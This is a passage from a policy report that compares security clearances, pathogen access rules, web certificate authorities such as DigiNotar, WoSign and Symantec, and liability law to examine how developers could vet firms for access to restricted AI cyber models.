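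The inspector general also found that the IRS had no process for judging the quality of the investigations it received. AI developers that rely on outside credentials could easily have the same problem. If the developer paid the assessor, the assessor would have no incentive to please applicants, but a fee for each finished file would still reward rushed work. OPM's checks were weaker than the surprise visits in Gujarat, largely because USIS could predict where OPM would check.

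### What the adjudicators didn't know about Aaron Alexis

On 16 September 2013, Aaron Alexis killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard. He got in with credentials from his job at a subcontractor that updated Navy software. He qualified for that job because the Navy had given him a Secret clearance in 2008, when he was in the Navy Reserve. House Oversight Committee Democrats identify USIS as the company that did his background investigation, but that doesn't mean his file was one of those that skipped review.

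In 2004 the Seattle police arrested Alexis for shooting out the tyres of a construction worker's car. The investigators never obtained the police report. Navy officials said after the killings that the file they received described him as having deflated the tyres and did not mention a gun. An adjudicator might reasonably have overlooked deflated tyres, but would probably have wanted to know much more about a gun fired in anger.

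Nobody passed later warnings about Alexis to the adjudicators. Police in Texas arrested him in 2010 after he fired a shot through his ceiling. In August 2013 he told police in Rhode Island that he was hearing voices, and the police informed the local naval station. The Navy's investigation found that his employer had withdrawn his access for two days that month and restored it without reporting its concerns to the government.

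The Navy, the police and the employer each held part of the evidence. Even a good adjudicator could not have weighed facts they never received, and a second adjudicator with the same file would not have helped. Similarly, an AI developer that bans a testing firm without telling CREST leaves CREST without evidence about that firm.

### Jack Teixeira and the limits of need-to-know

Jack Teixeira had a valid Top Secret clearance and worked close to classified material, maintaining computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022 he shared classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with an online chat group. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

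He had the technical means to read the intelligence on the networks he maintained, but no need to read it. The unit had made this distinction even less clear by encouraging its computer staff to attend intelligence briefings, so that they would understand why their work mattered.

According to the Air Force inspector general's 2023 report, Teixeira's supervisors caught him taking notes on classified material in September 2022 and told him a month later to stop exploring intelligence. In January 2023 somebody saw him reading it again. Some members of his unit knew enough to alert security officials but held back, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that a full report could have shortened the leak by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

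A more thorough background investigation might not have prevented this, because the clearest evidence appeared after he had the job, when his supervisors were in a position to act on it. The administrators who pick Daybreak users within an approved firm have much the same responsibility. They may be reluctant to report a colleague if they expect OpenAI to cut off the whole firm. A developer would probably hear about more problems if it promised to suspend only the person concerned while it investigated.

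Withdrawing approval also does not keep a person out if their badge still works. Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, reports on lapses at about 20 US airports. Auditors found that the Transportation Security Administration had failed to enforce its screening rules, and some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying security notices.

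### Reusing another agency's clearance

Under reciprocity, one agency accepts a clearance that another has granted instead of investigating the person again. The second agency still decides which information the person needs, so accepting the clearance doesn't require it to share any particular file.

Reciprocity saves a great deal of time when it works. Within the Defense Department, DCSA takes up to two days to approve a vetted worker's move to a new organisation at the same level or a lower one. Reciprocity between departments is harder to assess. GAO found in 2024 that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances, had no reliable data on how often agencies granted it.

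AI developers could benefit from similar reciprocity. If Anthropic had verified a testing firm's identity and background checks, OpenAI could accept that result and decide for itself which model the firm should get. The firm would save weeks, but any mistake by Anthropic would affect OpenAI too. Reciprocity therefore works best if whoever accepts an earlier decision also learns about any doubts that have arisen since. In the clearance system, however, such doubts can also cause delays. According to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, contractors complain that an unresolved security alert can stop an employee from moving to a new project, and that nobody can tell them when the government will resolve it.

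### From periodic to continuous vetting

The government used to reinvestigate cleared people at fixed intervals, typically every five years for Top Secret and ten for Secret. Alexis's Secret clearance would not have come up for review until about 2018. Agencies could also fall far behind on reinvestigations. The Treasury inspector general reported that by October 2017 the IRS had nearly 26,000 employees who needed a completed reinvestigation, and that it had completed none for its moderate-risk staff since 2013.

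Under continuous vetting, computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff to possible problems. One part of this is the FBI's Rap Back service, which notifies an agency when police arrest someone whose fingerprints are enrolled. In February, DCSA (2026) announced that it was extending Rap Back to more contractors. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026.

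Alerts would probably have flagged Alexis's 2010 arrest. They might not have picked up his 2013 conversation with the Rhode Island police, because the police didn't arrest him. They also would not have revealed Teixeira's behaviour at work, because the evidence was in his supervisors' memories and notes rather than in an outside database.

The number of alert cases awaiting further investigation tripled in the same quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's supplement.

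An AI developer can watch approved users more closely than this, because it can see what they ask the model to do. But it won't know if a tester has been arrested. A vetting body with lawful access to arrest records could warn the developer without sharing the details, and the developer could pause the tester's access while someone looked into it.

### How long a clearance takes

DCSA recently gave an industry advisory committee these average times for contractors' first clearances, which ClearanceJobs reported:

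| Step | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Adjudicating a security clearance takes longer than gathering the facts. An AI developer that hired outside assessors to speed up its reviews could face the same delay, because finished reports would pile up waiting for the few people allowed to decide.

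Contractors appear to wait longer than most. Across the cases DCSA handles, investigations averaged 82 days for high-risk positions, which include those needing Top Secret clearances, and 57 days for moderate-risk ones, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The goals are 45 and 15 days. ClearanceJobs (2026) reported that the backlog fell from a peak of 725,000 cases in April 2018 to about 100,000 in January 2026. It then grew to 121,000 according to the council's main report for April to June, or to more than 152,000 according to the supplement for the same quarter.

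Older figures understated how long clearances took. Officials traditionally reported the average for the fastest 90% of cases, and GAO found that DCSA had miscalculated that average. DCSA was supposed to exclude only the 10% of cases that took longest overall, but it also excluded the slowest cases at each step, which made every step look quicker. For example, the General Services Administration took an average of 36 days to start a case, but the official figure was 28. DCSA made this error from 2020 to 2024 and has since corrected it. GAO found that 36 of the 42 timeliness figures it examined for one quarter were wrong, 30 of them because of this error.

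The council now reports the average time for all cases. AI developers that publish approval times should do the same, because an average that excludes the slowest 10% would probably leave out applicants with unusual histories, such as freelancers and foreign firms.

To reduce delays, an agency can let a new employee start work before the full investigation is finished if it makes a preliminary determination, after some quick checks, that the person is safe enough to begin. About 80% of workers start this way, according to the council's supplement, although agencies' reports were incomplete. These determinations took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions and 11 for moderate-risk ones. Anthropic does something similar when it gives a testing firm Defense Access while still reviewing its Red Team application.

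Many jobs can't begin until a clearance is granted. In September 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had about 250 people it had screened and hired who were still waiting for clearances (Smalley 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). Each month they all wait, the agency loses nearly 21 person-years of work. It had already lost about a third of its staff over the previous year or so. The delay therefore also hurts the hospitals, banks and utilities that CISA is meant to help under Executive Order 14409.

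The government also loses some good candidates whom adjudicators never refused and who don't appear in these figures. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified people have given up on government work because of the vetting process.

For AI access, 243 days would be hopeless, given how quickly developers replace their cyber models.

### Challenging a refusal

Under Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, an agency that refuses someone a clearance must explain its reasons in writing, in as much detail as national security allows. If the applicant asks, it must also provide the documents behind those reasons, subject to the same limit. The applicant can hire a lawyer, reply in writing and appear in person before someone other than the investigators. A panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field, hears any appeal.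 An agency head can withhold one of these procedures by certifying that providing it would damage national security.

Defence contractors' employees can also have a hearing before an administrative judge, where they can call witnesses and question those who testify against them. This right grew out of *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), in which the Supreme Court ruled for an engineer who had lost his job over statements from informants he could not confront.

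Courts seldom review whether a clearance denial was justified. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. The Supreme Court ruled that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures and whether the job needed a clearance, but could not decide whether Egan deserved one. The justices reasoned that the executive branch must judge who might betray secrets, and that nobody has a right to a clearance. Courts can still hear some constitutional claims, such as claims of religious discrimination.

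The panel gives applicants a real chance to correct a factual mistake, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. It offers less protection when the agency has the facts right but judges them too harshly, because the agency head appoints the panel and courts do not normally reconsider the merits.

A developer could not rely on *Egan* to defend its own refusals, because the ruling rests on the president's authority over national security. But officials might well cite *Egan* if they told the developer to refuse an applicant. AI programmes would need their own appeal process.

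### A different split for dangerous pathogens

US rules for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola virus, divide the decisions differently. The FBI checks whether the law bars a person from handling them, for instance because of a serious criminal conviction. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture then grants, limits or refuses access. Those agencies also register and inspect laboratories, which must make sure that each person has suitable training.

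The FBI's task is narrower than a clearance investigation because it mostly involves applying a fixed list of legal bars. This makes the results more predictable, although the FBI could miss a dangerous person with a clean record. The agency that grants access also understands the hazard and has seen where the work takes place. A similar AI programme might have a government body check names and criminal records, while the developer or a technical agency judges whether the firm can use a particular model safely.

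### What would not transfer to AI access

The US government grants clearances almost exclusively to US citizens, with narrow exceptions for foreigners who have rare expertise. An AI programme that required a clearance would shut out most of the world's defenders, including people who maintain software that American hospitals and banks use. The Commerce Department's nationality limits on Anthropic's models in June had a similar effect. The pathogen rules are more flexible. They bar only certain groups, such as most nationals of states that Washington lists as sponsors of terrorism, so many foreign scientists can work in US laboratories. Even with more flexible rules, an American agency would struggle to check the past of someone who has never lived in the United States.

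Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own. A government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor each applicant for a particular job. This is an obstacle for independent researchers such as freelance bug hunters, who have no employer to sponsor them. A professional body could perhaps sponsor them for AI access if it took responsibility for supervising them.

A clearance also provides no evidence of technical skill. The thirteen guidelines concern loyalty, honesty and judgement, so a cleared accountant and a cleared penetration tester have met the same criteria. A developer would still need results from something like a CREST examination to tell them apart.

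The need-to-know test would also have to change. An official can decide whether an analyst's work requires a file because the file's contents stay the same. A model that writes exploits can be used against a different target with every request, so a firm's general need for the model is weak evidence that any particular use is proper. The developer could instead approve access for a specific job, with the client's consent, a list of target systems and an end date.

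## Web certificates: auditors, certificate authorities and browser makers

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that the site belongs to the bank. The site presents a certificate, a digitally signed file that ties its web address to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority signs this file after checking that the applicant controls the address. An auditor examines the authority, and the browser maker decides whether to add it to the list of authorities its browser accepts. If the signature leads back to an authority on the list, the page opens normally. Otherwise the user usually sees a warning.

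Certificate authorities vet websites, auditors vet the certificate authorities, and the browser maker is the release authority. The browser maker treats the audit as an advisory credential. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* (2025) lists audits as one of seven groups of requirements, along with others such as incident reporting. Browser makers have punished certificate authorities for bad vetting, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has punished an auditor.

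Any authority on the list can vouch for any website, so an attacker needs to fool or break into only one. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, put the number of authorities at about 600 in 2011. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure that year would be about 45%. An AI developer that accepts any of several credentials has a similar problem, because a malicious applicant will choose the easiest.

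### DigiNotar's clean audit

On 1 November 2010 PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, met two European standards for issuing certificates. The approval ran for three years, with a check every year.

Less than eight months later, an intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers. *Black Tulip*, the security company Fox-IT's report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), traces how the intruder reached the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July 2011 and created the first false certificate on 10 July. The report identifies 531 false certificates in all. Somebody used one to pose as Google to roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran, and may have read their email and collected their passwords.

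The intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers. DigiNotar kept its logs on those servers, and the intruder had tampered with the logs, so nobody could compile a full list of the false certificates. ENISA adds that DigiNotar had weak administrator passwords and no antivirus protection. Some of these faults may have appeared after the audit, but the log storage problem probably existed before it, since companies seldom change how they store logs suddenly.

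DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about. It didn't tell Mozilla, although one was for Mozilla's add-ons site. The Google certificate became public only on 28 August. Mozilla then removed DigiNotar from its list entirely, as Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* explains.

Mozilla at first made an exception for certificates that DigiNotar issued under a Dutch government programme, at the request of the government's computer emergency team, which had judged them safe. Within days the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew that judgement, and Mozilla dropped the exception. The government knew more about the programme than Mozilla did, but it also depended on DigiNotar to keep its own websites running.

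In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, a post to Mozilla's public mailing list, Schultze (2011) asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting PricewaterhouseCoopers' audits. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson replied that Mozilla had not yet decided. Another participant, Jean-Marc Desperrier, first wanted to know whether the standard had been too weak, DigiNotar had deceived the auditor, or the auditor had done a poor job. In his view, only the last would justify dropping the auditor. A former auditor on the list doubted that Mozilla could ever find out, because it lacked the expertise to challenge the auditor's account and other audit firms would protect their industry.

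Lucas Adamski suggested a simpler rule. If an attacker broke into an authority that had passed an audit, Mozilla would stop accepting that auditor's reports for six months, then for twelve months after a second case and permanently after a third. This would give auditors a reason to look harder without anyone having to prove negligence. But it would punish a careful auditor whose client was unlucky, and auditors might refuse the clients who most needed inspecting.

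### Public logs of certificates

Neither DigiNotar nor anyone else could say which certificates it had issued. Google has since invented Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates as authorities issue them. An authority submits the details of a new certificate to a log, which returns a signed timestamp. The authority can include that timestamp in the certificate, and browsers can reject certificates that lack one.

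A bank can search the logs for its own web address and find certificates it never asked for. If browsers had required timestamps from the logs, whoever attacked DigiNotar would have had to log the false Google certificate for browsers to accept it, and Google could have noticed it within hours or days instead of seven weeks. The logs don't prevent an authority from making a mistake, and somebody has to check them.

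With the certificate logs, the browser maker doesn't have to depend on what an authority tells its auditor. A PCI assessor sees only a sample, whereas anyone with time and skill can examine every certificate in the logs. PKI Consortium (2016), an industry body, called the logging system an effective way to monitor authorities.

### WoSign and the auditor Mozilla stopped accepting

In 2016 the timestamps helped reveal that WoSign, a Chinese authority, was putting false dates on certificates. Authorities had agreed to stop using SHA-1, an ageing way to compute the digest they sign, from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced this by rejecting SHA-1 certificates dated after the deadline. But authorities write the dates themselves, so WoSign could issue a certificate in 2016 and date it 2015.

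Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* describes 62 SHA-1 certificates dated 20 December 2015, a Sunday. WoSign's staff normally issued this type by hand during Chinese working hours, with a visible gap for lunch, but the times on these 62 were spread across the day and night. Six contained log timestamps, which were 10 to 28 days later than the certificate date. WoSign had issued 898 certificates of the same class with log timestamps, and the two dates differed by no more than 51 hours in all the others.

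WoSign admitted wrongly issuing those six, which it blamed on delays and a software bug, and two more that a researcher had obtained himself. Outsiders had direct proof of all eight. WoSign insisted that the rest, for which the evidence was circumstantial, were genuine.

The investigation also found that WoSign had secretly bought another authority, StartCom. On 8 June 2016, a StartCom certificate for an Australian payments company appeared in the logs, one day after the company's old SHA-1 certificate expired. The new certificate was also dated 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. Mozilla concluded that StartCom had back-dated it using WoSign's system.

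WoSign's auditor was the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists several faults that the audits missed. One flaw let an applicant who had proved control of one web address add any other address to the certificate. WoSign argued that this was too technical for most auditors to find, and Mozilla accepted that an authority has to disclose such problems to its auditor. The auditor had less excuse for overlooking other faults, many of which Google thought a competent auditor should have noticed. For example, most of WoSign's certificates had missing or incorrect policy codes.

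In October 2016, Mozilla announced that Firefox would reject WoSign and StartCom certificates dated after October 21, and that Mozilla would no longer accept audits from Ernst & Young Hong Kong (Mozilla, *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, 2016). A week later, Google announced its own decision to distrust the two companies' certificates (Whalley, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, 2016).

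Mozilla could not take away Ernst & Young's licence, but it could stop accepting the firm's audits without anyone's permission. A certificate authority that wants Firefox to accept its certificates has no use for an auditor whose reports Mozilla rejects. In the case of the flawed payment terminals, however, GCHQ and the banks' association each left it to someone else to deal with the laboratory. An AI developer could do what Mozilla did. If one CREST auditor kept passing careless firms, Anthropic could reject that auditor's work and still accept work from CREST's other auditors.

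Mozilla also proposed that before readmission, WoSign would need an audit by a firm Mozilla had agreed to and a review of its software by a firm Mozilla had chosen. These requirements limit a certificate authority's freedom to look for a lenient auditor, much as random assignment did for the factories in Gujarat, but they apply only after the authority has been caught breaking the rules.

### Symantec and the withdrawals since

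Symantec was a much larger authority. In January 2017 an independent researcher found 108 certificates that it had issued improperly, according to Boing Boing (2017). Google's Chrome team investigated, and each round of questions to Symantec revealed more. The count grew from an initial 127 suspect certificates to at least 30,000, issued over several years, according to *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, a blog post that reproduces Google's announcement.

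In March Google proposed gradually shortening the lifetime it would accept for Symantec certificates to less than a year. Qualys' *Google and Mozilla are Deprecating Existing Symantec Certificates* (2017) says the plan seemed likely to paralyse Symantec's business. Months of public argument followed. In May Mozilla's Gerv Markham invited comments on what Mozilla should add to Google's plan, and asked people to explain why each demand was "necessary and proportionate". In the end Symantec agreed to hand its certificate operations to another authority, DigiCert, and Google gave websites more time.

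Chrome and Firefox have since removed several other authorities, and Google has named repeated failures to improve as a reason. Entrust, which lost Chrome's trust in 2024, had been very slow to revoke faulty certificates, according to Sectigo's *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* (2024). Sectigo competes with Entrust, but Google also cited a series of incident reports that had damaged its confidence in Entrust's competence and integrity, according to *Google cuts ties with Entrust in Chrome over trust issues* (2024). In 2025 Google stopped trusting Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. Google requires an authority to bring Chrome's users more value than risk, according to its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*.

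| Authority | New certificates | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar (2011) | Firefox blocked them at once | Firefox blocked them within days |
| WoSign and StartCom (2016) | Firefox rejected those dated after 21 October 2016 | Firefox accepted them until January 2018 |
| Symantec (2017) | Chrome rejected those issued after 1 December 2017 | Chrome rejected them in two steps during 2018 |
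| Entrust (2024) | Chrome rejected those first logged after 11 November 2024 | Chrome kept accepting them |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock (2025) | Chrome rejected those issued after 31 July 2025 | Chrome kept accepting them |

Google set the cut-off for Entrust certificates by their log timestamps rather than the dates Entrust wrote in them. Mozilla had relied on the written dates for WoSign, even though it had just caught WoSign falsifying them, and could only threaten to distrust all WoSign certificates if it happened again.

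Some removals in 2026 were not for misconduct. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026) says Chrome was dropping three of DigiCert's roots, the master certificates at the top of each chain, on 1 July because Google now requires separate roots for websites. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* sets a timetable for retiring roots by age, and in April Mozilla stopped trusting those with keys created in 2006 and 2007 for websites. Ordinary breaches also become public. In July Chrome told the certificate authority Firmaprofesional that it had broken the rule on separate roots, and the authority's incident report, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), is on Mozilla's open bug tracker.

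### Why withdrawal takes so long

When a browser suddenly rejects an authority's certificates, it also blocks the honest websites that bought them. Even though DigiNotar was a small authority, the Dutch government arranged for Microsoft to delay the update rejecting its certificates while government sites switched supplier, according to SCL's *The DigiNotar Case*. Citizens could still use public services, but someone may have been intercepting their connections.

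Comodo, which had about a quarter of the world market, suffered a similar break-in in March 2011. Browser makers blocked the false certificates but kept Comodo on their lists of trusted authorities. Mozilla praised Comodo for reporting the attack immediately, and one reader of Mozilla's DigiNotar announcement argued that removing Comodo would only teach other authorities to hide their mistakes. But ENISA suggested that authorities of that size might be "too large to fail". Because Comodo was both prompt and large, we can't tell from its case which of the two kept it on the lists. Symantec's removal suggests that size delays an authority's removal but doesn't rule it out.

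After Google stopped accepting new Symantec certificates, it phased out the existing ones, starting with those issued before June 2016 because they carried the most risk (Google's *Symantec Legacy PKI*). The process took about a year and a half from the first proposal to the last step, and throughout that time Chrome accepted some certificates from an authority Google no longer trusted.

If an AI developer lost confidence in a vetting body, it could immediately stop accepting that body's credential from new applicants. It could then re-examine existing holders, starting with those that have access to the least restricted models. This would be much easier if approvals expired regularly and no single body had vouched for most of the firms.

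### A judge with its own certificate business

Commenting on Mozilla's announcement about DigiNotar, a reader named Ken Dawber objected that one organisation was acting as "judge, jury and executioner" and that innocent website owners would suffer. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz replied that nobody has a right to a place on Mozilla's list, and that users who disagree can choose another browser. He also argued that leaving DigiNotar in place would have endangered far more people than removing it harmed. His last point is strong, but being free to change browsers doesn't help a shop whose customers all see a warning.

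Browser makers can use this power for more than punishing misconduct. From September 2027, Chrome will accept at most two active website roots from each certificate authority, so DigiCert has had to plan to move all its brands to new roots.

Google also runs a certificate authority, so it makes rules for its competitors. Its position closely resembles that of an AI developer choosing among rival security vendors. In sahsanu's *[OffTopic] Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, a 2017 forum thread, one user half-jokingly asked whether Google's new certificate business explained its treatment of Symantec. Another thought Symantec's failure to meet the industry's rules was a more likely reason. The joke isn't evidence of a motive, and Google describes the final plan as a consensus among browser makers. Still, other certificate authorities have to trust that Google's browser team ignores the interests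 of Google's certificate business.

The browser makers' main answer is that they publish their rules and debate decisions in public. Google says in *Moving Forward, Together* that comments from certificate authorities helped shape its limit on how long a root certificate can stay on Chrome's list. Mozilla posted its evidence against WoSign, which let outsiders check the dates, then asked for corrections and set out WoSign's replies before deciding.

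Mozilla's process was open, but WoSign had no appeal beyond the Mozilla official who made the final decision. Still, WoSign knew exactly what Mozilla accused it of, and other browser makers could look at the same evidence and disagree. A security firm that Anthropic or OpenAI turns down has neither advantage.

### What an AI access log could record

A website shows its certificate to every visitor, so logging it publicly reveals little, but an approved firm's work with a cyber model is private. If a tester used GPT-6 Cyber to break into a hospital, the hospital might find the intrusion without ever learning which model wrote the exploit or who vouched for the tester. OpenAI might find out from its own records, but no outside researcher could discover the misuse from public logs, the way one discovered Symantec's improper certificates.

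Publishing those records would be dangerous. A defender might use the model to confirm a flaw in a hospital's software, and the software's maker might need weeks to fix it. Anyone who read the request in the meantime would know where to attack. Even an entry with only a product name and a date would give attackers a useful hint.

Developers could more safely log approvals. Each entry could give the date, the level of access and the vetting body, with a code in place of the firm's name so that thieves couldn't identify it. A trusted timestamp would prevent anyone from altering the history. If the developer removed a firm for misuse, it would add the removal to the firm's entry. Outsiders might then see, for example, that one vetting body had 3 removals among 400 firms and another had 3 among 40, and ask the second what checks it was doing.

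Such a log would still depend on the developer to detect and report misuse. If the developer missed an attack or chose not to report it, its vetting bodies would look better than they were. To catch such omissions, an independent reviewer would have to examine a sample of the private usage records in confidence and protect them as carefully as the developer does.

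## Responsibility for a wrong grant and a wrong refusal

If an approved user attacks someone with a restricted cyber model, the user is to blame, but the user's employer, the vetting body and the developer also helped to give the attacker access to the model. This is an example of what the political scientist Dennis Thompson (1980) called the problem of many hands. He observed that so many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results.

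People usually blame whoever was in charge, or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both answers distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely. He also examined when officials' excuses on these two counts hold. An assessor might argue that the developer would have approved the firm anyway. The developer might argue that it could not have known the assessor was careless, but that excuse is weak if it could have asked for the assessor's notes and didn't.

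Asking who was responsible can mean asking who caused the harm, who could have prevented it, who has to explain it or who has to pay for it. These can all be different parties. In the CardSystems breach, hackers caused the loss, a more careful assessor might have prevented it, and a bank said it had paid the penalties.

### Two cases under four arrangements

Dunmore Lane, an invented testing firm with 40 staff, was accredited and had access to a model that writes exploits with few restrictions. One of its testers used the model to break into a former client's payroll system and copied the records to sell. His manager had reprimanded him that spring for testing systems outside a contract. The accrediting body had received a complaint about the firm's supervision but had not read it. The developer's monitoring had flagged his late-night requests targeting an unfamiliar address. Each fact could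 have had an innocent explanation, but together they would have justified suspending him.

In the other case, criminals encrypt a rural hospital's records. The hospital's security contractor, an honest company of four people, applies for access to a restricted model to trace how the criminals got in. A reviewer refuses because the company is only eight months old. The hospital diverts emergency patients for nine days, though nobody can prove that the model would have shortened the outage. The warning signs that the refusal was a mistake are that the hospital knew the contractor and had authorised the work, and that a founder's former employer could have confirmed his ten years of experience.

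| Case and arrangement | Who held the warning signs | Who could act | Who should explain | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, one company decides | Firm and developer; nobody asked the accrediting body | Firm or developer | Firm and developer | Victim can sue the tester and perhaps the firm; a claim against the developer is uncertain |
| Intrusion, advisory credential | Firm, developer and vetting body | Firm or developer; the vetting body can only withdraw its credential | Developer for relying on the credential, vetting body for issuing it | The same, plus a weak claim against the vetting body |
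| Intrusion, joint approval | Firm, developer and vetting body | Firm or developer; the vetting body too, if it can withdraw its approval | Developer and vetting body | The same, but each can blame the other |
| Intrusion, binding credential | Firm, developer and vetting body | Firm or vetting body; the developer only if the rules let it suspend holders | Vetting body for the approval, developer for its monitoring | The same, but the developer can argue that it had to grant access |
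| Refusal, one company decides | Hospital and contractor | Developer | Developer | Reapply or try another developer |
| Refusal, advisory credential | Hospital and contractor | Developer, even if the contractor has no credential | Developer | Reapply with a credential or try another developer |
| Refusal, joint approval | Hospital and contractor | Only the party that refused | The party that refused | Ask that party to reconsider, if the contractor knows which it was |
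| Refusal, binding credential | Hospital and contractor | Vetting body; the developer if it also admits firms without the credential | Vetting body | The vetting body's appeal process, if it has one |

In the intrusion case, a vetting body has evidence that the developer lacks, but the evidence helps only if somebody passes it on. The victim's position is nearly the same under each arrangement. The tester may have no money, and a court may decide that his employer isn't liable for a crime he committed at night for his own gain.

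The hospital's position gets worse under joint approval, because a sympathetic developer can't overrule the vetting body. The hospital has no clear claim for compensation under any arrangement.

### When US law makes a certifier pay

A credential is a statement that other people act on, so the obvious claim against a careless vetting body is negligent misrepresentation. For this claim, many American courts follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law. ConstructionRisk's *Architect not liable to home purchaser for economic losses* (2016) quotes the rule, under which someone who, in the course of business, carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their own business dealings can be liable for the money those others lose by relying on it.

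Reliance is often the hardest part to prove. In one case, a firm certified to a Vermont state agency that a house's sewage system met its permit. The system failed, and the house's buyers sued. The Vermont Supreme Court ruled against them in 2015 because they had not shown that they relied on the certificate.

Even someone who relied on a report may lose a lawsuit over it. Berkman Klein Center's *B. Economic Harm* reproduces a Massachusetts ruling about an investor that said it had relied on an audit when it bought shares in a company called Gulf. About two years later, Gulf filed for bankruptcy and the shares became worthless. The court held that the auditor had breached no duty to the investor, because it had not prepared the audit to influence that purchase.

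In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court likewise held that auditors owe no general duty of care to anyone except their client. They can still be liable to people who rely on a careless misstatement in the report in a transaction the auditor meant to influence. An auditor that commits deliberate fraud is liable to a wider group, including third parties it could reasonably have foreseen.

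A developer that received an assessor's report on Dunmore Lane would fit section 552 well. The assessor wrote the report for the developer, which relied on it when granting access, so the developer might recover the cost of investigating the intrusion. The former client never saw or relied on the report. The developer would therefore have the best claim against the assessor, although the client suffered most.

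Physical injury could change this. Section 311 of the Restatement covers careless false information that leads to physical harm, including harm to third parties whom the speaker should have expected to be in danger. The law firm Severson & Werson cites *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), in which a California court let a shopper who slipped in new shoes sue the magazine publisher that had endorsed the shoes. If an attacker with a restricted model disabled hospital equipment, injured patients could argue that the assessor should have foreseen the danger when it vouched for the attacker. They would still have to persuade a court to hold the assessor liable for someone else's crime.

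A government agency that vets applicants is harder to sue. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for negligence, excludes claims arising from misrepresentation.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

European courts have spent more than a decade considering whether a certifier must compensate injured patients. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants worldwide until 2010, many filled with industrial-grade silicone. EU law required a notified body, usually a private company, to assess the manufacturer before it could sell them, and PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. According to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015), TÜV has maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves.

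A German patient, Mrs Schmitt, sued TÜV and lost, then lost on appeal. CMS's *PIP-case* (2017) describes how Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body must do. The EU court answered in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a product might break the rules. It left the conditions for compensation to national law, which differs from country to country (Taylor Wessing, 2017).

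German courts consistently sided with TÜV. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 German decisions in its favour. French courts disagreed with one another:

- In 2013 a lower court ordered TÜV to pay patients and distributors millions of euros.
- In July 2015 an appeal court overturned that ruling, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages.
- In 2017 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 plaintiffs, as Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants* reports.
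- In February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered it to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff in a case involving more than 13,000 women.
- In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal dismissed many other claims, notably those over implants from before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021).

These conflicting appeal rulings led to four more decisions from France's highest court in 2023, which TÜV Rheinland describes in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

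The Aix judges found that TÜV should have noticed that PIP was making far more implants than its purchases of approved gel allowed, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). In the criminal case against PIP's executives, the French courts recognised TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud (Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*). But as CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* explains, a manufacturer's fraud does not always protect the certifier, because a court may decide that a thorough inspection would have uncovered it. On the Aix court's view, TÜV could have prevented some of the harm PIP caused.

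A court that took the same view of an AI assessor might ask why the assessor had not questioned why a firm with only two paying clients wanted access for 75 people. If the programme had published beforehand which records an assessor must compare, it would be easier for the assessor to defend its decision and for a victim to challenge it.

### What the developers' terms require

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published terms are much clearer about who pays for a wrong grant or refusal than about who explains it. The table draws on Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's addendum for organisations as it stood in August 2026, and both companies' guidance for applicants.

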